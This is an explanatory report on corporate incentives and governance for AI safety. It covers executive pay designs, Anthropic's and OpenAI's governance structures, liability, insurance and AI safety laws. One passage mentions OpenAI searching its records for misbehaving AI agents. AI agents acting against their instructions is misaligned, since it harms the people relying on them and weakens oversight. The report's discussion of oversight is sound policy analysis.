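Inside debt, unlike shares, gives executives a financial reason to limit the damage from an accident even when the company can't cover all of it. Suppose an AI company can pay out $100 billion, and its executives' deferred pay ranks equally with victims' claims. If the company owes $200 billion in damages, the executives get back half of their deferred pay. If it owes $2 trillion, they get back 5 percent. Shares would be worthless in both cases.

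To use inside debt this way, a company would have to owe its executives amounts that were significant compared with the value of their shares, and leave that money unprotected in a bankruptcy. This is feasible for a hired executive but hardly feasible for a founder with $20 billion in shares.

### Making executives wait

Deferred pay and long holding periods keep executives' money at risk until problems have had time to appear. If a hidden fault has a 25 percent chance of coming to light each year, the chance that it will come to light before an executive can sell shares is 25 percent with a one-year holding period, 58 percent with three years, and 76 percent with five.

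Deferred pay also works like a penalty the company has collected in advance. In the example, $1.3 million of deferred pay would give the option holder as strong an incentive to test as a $1.3 million penalty, and nobody would have to sue to collect the money.

Britain required banks and investment firms to defer more of their bonuses from 2010. *Regulation of Executive Compensation* found that firms complied, and found some evidence that their risk fell. But the deferred bonuses became less closely tied to performance, which weakened the incentive the rule was meant to create. Chief executives also became more likely to leave voluntarily, including relative to those at American banks.

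Departures would be a bigger problem in AI, where Meta has reportedly offered signing bonuses of $100 million. A new employer can replace the pay an executive forfeits by leaving, so an executive who expects such an offer has little to fear from deferral. To prevent this, a company could let departing executives keep their deferred pay but leave it at risk until the original payout date. They would still lose money if a model they had launched turned out to be dangerous.

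A wait of three to five years would probably be long enough for many faults to show up in a product that the company replaces every few months. It would do little about harm that builds up slowly, like DuPont's pollution. Staff who can't sell their shares for years also have reason to keep bad news from outsiders for longer.

### Capping the bonus

In 2013, the European Union simply capped senior bankers' bonuses at the size of their salaries, or twice that if shareholders agreed. The idea was that bankers with less to gain from a big win would take fewer risks.

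Suppose a banker had a salary of €1 million and could earn a bonus of up to €3 million. The bank can respond to the cap by raising the salary to €2 million and offering a bonus of up to €2 million. The banker still gets €4 million in the best year, but now gets €2 million in the worst year instead of €1 million. The cap has therefore reduced both what the banker gains from success and what the banker loses from failure.

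In *Compensation Regulation in Banking*, Colonnello, Koetter and Wagner (2023) found that banks raised salaries to make up for the bonus cap. They found no fall in the banks' risk, though they called their evidence "only suggestive". More executives left on average, but chief executives of poorly performing banks accounted for the increase. In an earlier version (2018), they reported that many of their results pointed to more risk, including to the wider financial system.

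IWH's *Study on Europe's top bankers* describes a reasonable comparison between bankers whose pay had to change and bankers whose pay already met the rule. The economists also allowed for the European debt crisis and new capital rules, but banks that relied heavily on bonuses may still have differed from the others in ways that affected their risk.

A similar cap would probably do even less at an AI company. Anthropic's salaries are already high, and it could raise them further. More importantly, much of the money that might tempt its staff comes from shares they already own, which a limit on future bonuses wouldn't affect.

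### Taking pay back

A clawback requires executives to return pay after misconduct or after the company corrects its accounts. This discourages them from inflating this year's profit, because they could lose their bonus if the inflation is discovered.

DeHaan, Hodge and Shevlin (2013), in *Does Voluntary Adoption of a Clawback Provision Improve Financial Reporting Quality?*, found that companies' reporting improved after they adopted clawbacks. Some of these companies may have been cleaning up their accounts anyway. Chan, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Substitution between Real and Accruals-Based Earnings Management*, found that, as a side effect, clawbacks led executives to rely less on accounting choices to reach their targets and more on cuts in real spending.

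That shift could make a company less safe. Under a clawback, an executive short of a profit target has more reason to postpone a safety inspection than to book revenue early, because only booking revenue early could lead to a correction of the accounts and trigger the clawback.

American stock exchanges have required clawbacks since 2023. If a listed company corrects its accounts, it must recover any pay from the previous three years that executives received because of the wrong figures, even if they weren't at fault. Anthropic came under this rule when it listed. But the rule covers only pay that depends on financial results, not shares that an executive earns just by staying at the company, and a false safety report doesn't trigger it.

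A safety clawback would need different triggers, such as launching a model without a test the company had promised, or leaving a dangerous result out of a published report. Someone other than the chief executive would have to decide whether a trigger had been met. The company would also do better to withhold the pay until that decision, because recovering money already spent is slow and difficult. Executives might respond by making promises too vague to trigger the clawback, such as a promise to test "appropriately".

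### Paying for safety results

A company can also reward safety directly. *Workplace Safety Incentives, Board Risk Oversight, and Employee Safety* found fewer injuries at companies that based part of managers' pay on workplace safety, and more injuries where bonuses depended more strongly on performance. Boards that became mostly independent after American rules changed in the early 2000s were less likely to tie executives' pay to safety.

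The link to fewer injuries is only a correlation. If a factory's reported injuries drop from ten to six, it may have prevented four injuries, or four injured workers may have kept quiet. The US workplace safety regulator, OSHA, has warned about employers who enter uninjured workers in a prize draw or give a team a bonus if nobody gets hurt, according to SHRM, an association of human resources managers. If one worker reports a broken finger, the whole team loses its bonus. GAO's *Workplace Safety and Health*, a report by the US Congress's watchdog, found that three-quarters of American manufacturers had safety incentive programs or other workplace safety policies, some of which may affect whether workers report injuries.

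OSHA prefers rewards for finding hazards and helping to investigate accidents and near misses. SHRM's *Tying Safety Performance to Incentive Pay Can Backfire* similarly distinguishes counting past accidents from rewarding useful actions, such as completing safety training or reporting a near miss. Under the second kind of reward, a worker who reports honestly gains money instead of losing it.

Paying managers at an AI company for a low number of incidents would give them a reason not to look for them. Under such a scheme, OpenAI's managers would have lost their bonuses when the company searched its records for misbehaving agents. It would be safer to pay for completing every planned test, reporting faults before launch and fixing them quickly. Staff could still game these measures by reporting dozens of trivial faults, so someone independent would have to judge which faults mattered.

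The reward must also be large enough to offset the gain from launching now. In the opening example, an executive who can sell shares after one year earns $500,000 more by launching now, so a $50,000 bonus for finishing the tests wouldn't change the executive's decision.

### Bankers who married at the right time

The best evidence that personal liability makes managers more careful comes from nineteenth-century New England. If a banker there couldn't pay his debts, his creditors could generally take property that his wife had brought into the marriage. States then passed laws to protect wives' property, but only for couples who married afterward.

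If two bankers each owned $10,000 and their wives each brought $10,000 to the marriage, the one who married before the law could lose $20,000, while the one who married after it could lose $10,000. The two could be running similar banks in the same town, and few people choose when to marry based on the risk of a future banking crisis.

In *For Richer, for Poorer*, Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran (2021) used this difference to study banks between 1867 and 1880. Banks whose managers had married after a law took effect borrowed more relative to their capital, were slower to admit losses, and made more risky and fraudulent loans. They also lost more capital and deposits in the depression of 1873 to 1878.

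Bankers who married after a law were probably younger on average, and younger bankers may take more risks. But age alone wouldn't easily explain why the effects were largest among the bankers whose liability had fallen the most. Koudijs and colleagues also found no evidence that limiting liability increased investment, so the extra risk doesn't seem to have helped the local economy much.

This is stronger evidence than the studies of inside debt or safety bonuses, because the law changed what managers could lose without changing how their banks paid them. It also concerns dishonesty and hidden losses, which resemble the corner-cutting that critics fear in AI. Still, the depositors and creditors who bore a banker's losses could sue, while the victims of an AI accident may find it much harder to show which executive was responsible.

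Executives can often avoid personal liability because companies usually promise to cover their legal costs and buy insurance for them. A rich executive can also put money in a trust or a spouse's name. For liability to work at an AI company, a contract or law would have to make executives pay at least part of any penalty themselves. Some good candidates would then refuse the job, and others might delay useful products to protect their savings.

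Even very rich executives may be unable to pay a large penalty after an accident, because the accident can also wipe out the value of their shares. If an accident bankrupts the company, a founder who had $20 billion in its shares and $50 million elsewhere has only the $50 million left.

### What AI companies pay now

Anthropic paid Dario Amodei $18 million for 2025 and his sister Daniela, the company's president, $16.4 million, according to *Anthropic IPO filing shows CEO Dario Amodei earned $18M last year* (Stanciuc, 2026). Most of Dario Amodei's pay was stock and options. The board has also promised both of them restricted shares, some conditional on their staying at the company and some on its stock-market listing.

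Neither condition concerns safety. Shares that require an executive to stay make the executive wait, but they pay out even if the executive has ignored every warning. Shares tied to the listing may have given the Amodeis a small extra reason to avoid anything that would delay it.

These awards are tiny compared with what the founders already own. Amodei's pay for 2025 was less than 0.1 percent of a $20 billion stake, so redesigning it would barely change his incentives. To affect a founder's decisions, a company would need rules about existing shares, such as a limit on how many a founder can sell each year. Pay design can have more influence on the executives and researchers a company hires later.

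OpenAI's 110 staff in Britain received £87 million in salaries and £168 million in shares in one year, according to the company's British accounts, as reported in BriefTea's *OpenAI's 110 London staff got about £2.3m each last year*. The shares averaged about £1.5 million per person. A safety researcher paid this way loses money if a warning delays a launch and the share price falls.

Losing a job can be expensive too, because employees usually forfeit shares they haven't yet earned. In October 2026 three safety employees said OpenAI had fired them for being outspoken or working with outside researchers. The company said they had mishandled sensitive information (NPR, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, their letter to the company's safety bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that their former colleagues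 were now afraid to speak. Whoever is right about the firings, employees with more than a million pounds in unearned shares have good reason to avoid being fired.

OpenAI once had a kind of clawback that worked against safety. Under its contracts, departing staff could lose shares they had already earned if they refused to promise not to criticize the company. OpenAI dropped the term in 2024 after a public outcry.

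Some people who oversee AI companies have no stake in them. Anthropic's trustees, who can appoint most of its board, earn hundreds of thousands of dollars a year but get no shares, according to Weinberg, a reporter at *The Information*. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes them as "financially disinterested". The rules for outside safety assessors in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* include conflict disclosures and cool-off periods. Such periods usually require people to wait before moving between an assessor and the company it assesses.

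A company could pay its own safety staff in a similar way. It could replace their shares with an investment of equal value in a broad stock-market fund, and let anyone it dismissed after they raised a safety warning keep the money until an independent panel had reviewed the case. These staff would no longer lose much by delaying a launch, but they would also gain nothing by being careful, so the company would still need to hire people who cared about safety for other reasons.

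### When nobody could collect the penalty

All these designs work by making some outcomes worse for the executive. Suppose skipping a test earns an executive $1 million and adds a 1 percent chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone or destroys the courts and banks. Options, shares and deferred pay would all be worthless after such a catastrophe. A $2 billion penalty would deter the executive no more than a $2 million one, because nobody could collect either. Executives may still be careful because they want to live, but no contract can strengthen that motive.

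Pay can reduce this danger only through rewards and penalties that apply when the catastrophe doesn't occur. A board could remove some of the reward for hurrying, for example by making an award worth the same whether the launch is in January or July. It could also punish smaller failures that the same carelessness would cause, though this won't help with a danger that produces no smaller failures first. If skipping the test has a 20 percent chance of causing a visible but survivable accident, a penalty above $5 million would outweigh the $1 million gain.

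A penalty for skipping a test can be smaller and doesn't depend on an accident. If inspectors catch nine skipped tests out of ten, a penalty just above $1.1 million is enough. But they would need to know which tests the company had planned and whether it had run them, and the executive they were checking couldn't set the inspectors' pay.

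## Which ownership, oversight and legal designs reduce the danger?

Rewriting executives' contracts does not change a company's owners, rivals or legal duties, but other designs try to change these. A cap on investors' profits reduces their potential payoff, and an independent trust gives some decisions to people who own no shares. Liability law makes a company pay for harm to others, and an industry-wide rule can change how companies compete.

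### OpenAI's cap on profits

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015. To raise more money, it set up a for-profit arm in March 2019 and capped the first investors' returns at 100 times their investment. Someone who invested $10 million could receive at most $1 billion, and the nonprofit would get everything above the caps.

OpenAI said in May 2025 that it would drop the caps, and did so that October when it restructured. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26 percent of the company and a right to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years.

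A cap on investors' returns makes them more cautious only when they are close to it. Suppose an investment is worth $800 million, and the company can take a bet with equal odds of doubling that value or destroying it. Without a cap, the investor breaks even on average. With a cap of $1 billion, the investor can gain $200 million or lose $800 million, so the bet is a bad one. But if the investment is worth only $100 million, the cap doesn't affect the bet.

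The cap also gave the nonprofit an option-like payoff, because the nonprofit's largest gains would come only after OpenAI had made its investors very rich. The nonprofit's directors couldn't keep that money, but they might have wanted it for good causes. There is no good evidence on whether the cap made OpenAI more careful, because OpenAI's models, rivals and value all changed a great deal while the cap was in place.

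### Promising to share a windfall

A windfall clause is a company's promise to give away much of its profit if that profit becomes extremely large. O'Keefe and colleagues proposed it in 2020, mainly to share the benefits of AI more fairly. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), Bova, Müller and Harack asked whether it would also make an AI race safer, and whether companies would agree to it.

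They added the clause to Armstrong and colleagues' model of a race, in which companies take less care when they have more enmity, meaning that they value a rival's success less than their own. If every company signs, enmity falls from e to

```
e · (1 − τ) / (1 − τ·d)
```

Here τ is the share of the prize that the winner gives away. The other new term, d, measures how much less a company values donating money than keeping it. If d is 0.5, a company values $100 donated as much as $50 kept. The clause makes losing less bad for a company because the loser also values the winner's donations.

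The table applies their formulas to two companies that know each other's capabilities. It uses an enmity of 1, a d of 0.5 and the same variation in capability as the earlier table for this model. The last column gives each company's expected payoff, including the value it places on donations, as a share of what it would get by winning safely and keeping everything.

| Share of the prize pledged | Chance of disaster | Expected payoff for each company |
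|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 29% |
| Half | 30% | 35% |
| 90% | 9% | 46% |
| All | 0% | 50% |

Both companies would gain by promising to give everything away, because this would remove any reason to hurry. With five companies, the expected payoff without a clause is only about 7 percent, so they would gain even more by signing. Bova and colleagues found more generally that companies are more willing to join such an agreement when the race is more dangerous.

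The result depends on companies caring where the money goes. If they valued donations at only a fifth of their worth, these two companies would refuse to pledge everything. If they didn't value donations at all, d would be 1 and the clause would have no effect on safety, because losing would be as bad compared with winning as it is without the clause.

Bova and colleagues suggest making the promise binding only once every competitor has signed, so that no company has to commit first. They also found that companies would rarely want to back out after learning who was ahead. Enforcement is harder, since a company that wins an enormous prize might be powerful enough to obstruct the courts. OpenAI's cap was the closest thing to a windfall clause at a frontier company, but it applied only to OpenAI, which was able to remove it.

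### Directors with a public purpose

Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that shareholders in an ordinary company elect the directors, can remove them and often pay them in shares. Directors of a public benefit corporation must weigh the interests of people the company affects and a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. Anthropic's stated purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity.

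This legally protects directors who choose a costly delay but rarely forces them to choose one. Under Delaware law, which covers both companies, only shareholders can sue over how directors strike the balance, so people who are endangered but own no shares can't. A company can also give up the status, as xAI had done by May 2024. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that the public duty might lead some investors to pay less for the shares, but Anthropic still raised a record sum.

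OpenAI's foundation has more direct power. It can appoint and remove every director of the company, according to *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). Its safety committee can halt a release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. This power is unusually clear, and OpenAI can't quietly drop it because it is part of an agreement with California's attorney general.

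However, most of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, is an exception. Paul Christiano, who joined the foundation's board in September 2026, attends company board meetings without a vote. Ordinarily, Sam Altman or someone he designates decides whether a model is safe enough to release. Reports attribute OpenAI's decision to shelve a model in September to internal safety tests, so they don't show whether the committee would overrule Altman.

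### Who controls Anthropic?

Anthropic divides control between its founders and an independent trust. The table combines the description in Anthropic's share prospectus with details from Stokel-Walker and from *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

| Class of share | Holder | Voting power | Financial stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and others | At most 49.9% of general votes | Yes |
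| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% of general votes, which decide three of the seven board seats | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes the other four directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires it | Yes |

Trustees held four of the trust's five seats when Anthropic published its prospectus in October 2026. They were the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought the trust looked more like a body for good governance than one for AI safety.

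The trustees can't order Anthropic to delay a model. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the prospectus denies them any authority over daily management or strategy. But the trustees can choose directors who might order a delay, and replace directors who refuse. The rules before the listing also required Anthropic to warn them before certain major steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else.

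Even the right to appoint a board majority is useful only if the trustees fill the seats. The blogger loops (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that, as of early October 2026, one of the trust's four board seats had been empty since May. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, two of them Dario and Daniela Amodei. During those months, the trust's directors could not have outvoted the other three, and the chief executive could usually break a tie.

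The founders vote their special share as a group. If most of them can't agree, the share's votes split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. The share disappears if the group has fewer than three founders for 90 days. Until then, a founder can give away 98 percent of their Anthropic stake and still help control the company. That could be good for safety, since the founder would keep the power to accept a delay and have less to lose from one.

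### Who can overrule the trust?

Before the listing, a large enough majority of Anthropic's investors could end the trust and remove the directors it had chosen, according to Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*. Critics had long objected to this power. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post from AI Lab Watch, argued that Anthropic had never shown that the trust could do anything shareholders disliked. Harvard law professor Jesse Fried, whom Gioino interviewed, saw the power as a strength because he expected trustees who knew that investors could remove them to use their influence without going too far.

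The listing moved this power toward insiders. By Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, the founders and employees together can now overrule the trust. Other changes to the structure also need agreement from several groups. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reported that the trust agreement was secret until Anthropic filed it with the prospectus, and that employees lose their special voting shares if they join a competitor.

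Outside investors would now find it harder to remove trustees who insisted on a delay. But the insiders who could remove them could also lose a lot from a delay. Anthropic's staff held about $232 billion of shares at the listing, so a delay that lowered the price by 10 percent would have cost them about $23 billion. The trust is therefore strongest when the founders or employees agree with it. It is still useful if one group wants to be careful and another doesn't, but it offers little protection if belief in an enormous payoff has changed everyone's judgment.

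### The week OpenAI's board fired Altman

OpenAI's 2023 crisis is the best-known test of whether directors without a financial stake can act against people who have one. On November 17, the nonprofit's board fired Altman and said he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The board had the legal right to do this, and investors had no vote.

After OpenAI's board removed Altman, nearly all of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI and offered them jobs. The board agreed to bring Altman back four days after removing him, and most of the directors who had voted him out left.

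The staff had a financial reason to object. Investors had been preparing to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the firing put that sale in doubt. Many employees also admired Altman, and the board had told them very little about its reasons. We can't tell from the crisis how many would have threatened to leave if they had owned no shares.

The crisis also wasn't a direct test of a safety decision. Some reports linked the firing to safety concerns, but an independent review later attributed it to a breakdown in trust. The crisis does show that a board's legal powers may have little effect if the staff can leave together for a rival with money and computing power, because a company's value depends heavily on its researchers and the board can't order them to stay.

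Fried and Idan Reiter found only three companies that had ever given guardians of a mission the power to override investors: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. Ben & Jerry's had independent directors after Unilever bought it in 2000. In 2021 those directors refused to renew the license of the company that sold its ice cream in Israel, but Unilever overruled them the next year and gave the licensee permanent rights. Anthropic has not yet faced a comparable conflict.

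Three cases are too few to reject the idea, especially since both failures involved dramatic decisions. Delaying one model by two months is less likely to provoke a revolt than firing a popular chief executive. A board could also improve its chances by explaining its reasons and choosing a successor in advance. No frontier company's board is yet known to have imposed such a delay on managers who opposed it.

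### Making companies pay for near misses

Negligence by an AI company is hard to prove because experts disagree about how much care is enough. Under strict liability, the company pays for harm it causes however careful it was. This gives it a reason to take precautions that a court would not have thought to demand, including not launching at all.

Neither rule works well for a disaster that bankrupts the company or leaves nobody to sue. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposed addressing this by applying strict liability to advanced AI and adding punitive damages when a smaller accident reveals that a company had risked a much larger one.

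Suppose launching a model carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of a catastrophe costing $10 trillion. The expected harm is $10 billion, but no company could pay for the catastrophe. The flaw behind this risk also has a 10 percent chance of causing a $100 million accident. If a court adds $100 billion in punitive damages after that accident, the company's expected punitive damages are $10 billion, equal to the expected harm from the catastrophe.

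In principle, the company can't escape liability for the larger danger by preventing only the small accidents. If it halves their probability and leaves the larger danger unchanged, the proper damages double to $200 billion. But a court would have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened, and could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

Bankruptcy would still limit the penalty, since a company that can pay only $50 billion would face half the intended amount. The punitive damages in this example are also 1,000 times the compensation, and the US Supreme Court said in 2003 that few awards of ten times or more would be constitutional. Companies would have another reason to hide near misses or not to look for them. Like a penalty on executives, punitive damages can't help if a danger produces no smaller accidents first.

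### Compulsory insurance

Insurance can ensure that victims get paid, up to the policy limit. It can also make a company safer if the insurer inspects it and charges it less for taking better precautions. When Texas required oil and gas firms to carry insurance, small firms' environmental record improved substantially, which is some of the best evidence for any design in this field.

Insurers have decades of claims from oil wells but almost none from AI agents that break into other companies' computers. If an insurer can't tell a careful AI company from a careless one, it will charge both the same, and the careless one will have little reason to change. One bad model could also cause thousands of claims on the same day, which is much harder to insure than thousands of unrelated accidents.

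The American nuclear industry deals with part of this problem by pooling the cost of accidents. Each operator buys private insurance, and if an accident costs more than that, every operator has to contribute, so each has a reason to care how safely the others run their reactors. The pool covers only about $16 billion, however, and the law limits the operators' liability beyond that. A similar pool could make AI companies press for high standards across the industry, but no pool could cover a catastrophe that destroyed the insurers too.

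### The White House accord

All of these designs leave companies free to race. On September 29, 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They promised four layers of oversight, including internal controls, internal and external audits, and board supervision, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. The magazine also reported that the White House was considering whether to make the framework binding.

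The accord is voluntary for now, and Gan notes that it sets no penalties and no limit on speed. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized it as an instruction to the companies to press ahead and police themselves. No Chinese company signed it, nor did Europe's Mistral. In Gan's model, the accord's audits could reduce the danger by improving safety work, but they don't slow the race, because each company still gains as much from arriving early. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic will accept outside evaluators even if other companies don't, but wants other limits on speed to cover the whole industry.

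Gan also analyzed a different way to stop the race, in which every company immediately publishes everything it learns about making AI more capable. In Gan's model, no company could then get ahead, and all would slow to the pace that a common rule would set. But real companies would publish late and keep some findings secret. Publication would also give dangerous abilities to people who take no precautions, so the idea is more useful for understanding the race than as a policy.

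### The state laws

California, New York and Illinois have passed binding AI safety laws. California's has applied since January 2026 and requires large developers to publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. New York's takes effect on January 1, 2027 and covers frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must also publish frameworks, and they have 72 hours to report an incident, according to The Paypers's *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's law is similar and takes effect at the same time. Illinois was the first state to require annual independent audits, which begin in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026).

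These laws discourage one kind of corner-cutting by making it riskier for a company to hide an incident or quietly break a promise. They don't require the promise to be good. Under California's law, Anthropic could still have dropped its commitment to pause, as long as it published the new version and gave its reasons. A company also can't report an incident it hasn't noticed, so an audit should check how hard the company looks for incidents.

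The fines are tiny for a leading company. New York's maximum for a first violation is $1 million. Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, according to Mowshowitz, or about $1 million every eight minutes. The laws probably work more through embarrassment and the evidence they create for lawsuits than through the fines.

The three state laws bind every large developer that does enough business in those states, including rivals that would never comply voluntarily. Smaller developers are exempt from the main duties, even if their models are dangerous, and a foreign company with no American assets may be hard to punish. A national law could close some gaps between states. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft from June, includes sections on transparency, independent audits and protection for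 whistleblowers. Neither the accord nor the three state laws set a limit on development speed that binds all competitors.

### Which designs have the best evidence?

The table ranks the designs by how well the evidence supports them, starting with the strongest.

| Design | Evidence that it makes companies more careful | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Liability that companies can't escape, backed by compulsory insurance | Good: natural experiments on pollution, oil drilling and bankers' liability | Every company that courts can reach |
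| Ownership without profit-seeking shareholders | Moderate for ordinary financial risk: mutual thrifts gambled less and failed less often | One company at a time |
| Published frameworks, incident reports and audits | Limited: results from drug trials and company accounts suggest that outside checks help | Large developers in some states |
| Trusts and boards that can override investors | Weak: two failures and one case without a real test | One company at a time |
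| A common limit on speed | Models only | Every competitor, if governments could enforce it |
| A windfall clause | Models only | Companies that sign |
| Punitive damages for near misses | Theory only | Every company that courts can reach |
| A cap on profits | One example, with no measured effect on safety | One company at a time |

The last four are essentially untested as ways to make AI companies careful. Liability has the best evidence, but that evidence comes from harms that somebody could measure and pay for. A common speed limit has no such evidence, yet in Gan's model it reduces the danger far more than one company's restraint does. A government that adopted only well-tested designs would therefore do more about ordinary accidents than about the catastrophes that critics fear.

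Audits are a sensible place to start because several other designs depend on them. Courts can't punish near misses they don't know about, insurers can't reward care they can't observe, and governments can't enforce a limit on how fast AI is developed without knowing which models companies are training. Audits would be more useful if they covered every developer of dangerous models, whatever its revenue, and if someone other than the company chose the auditor.
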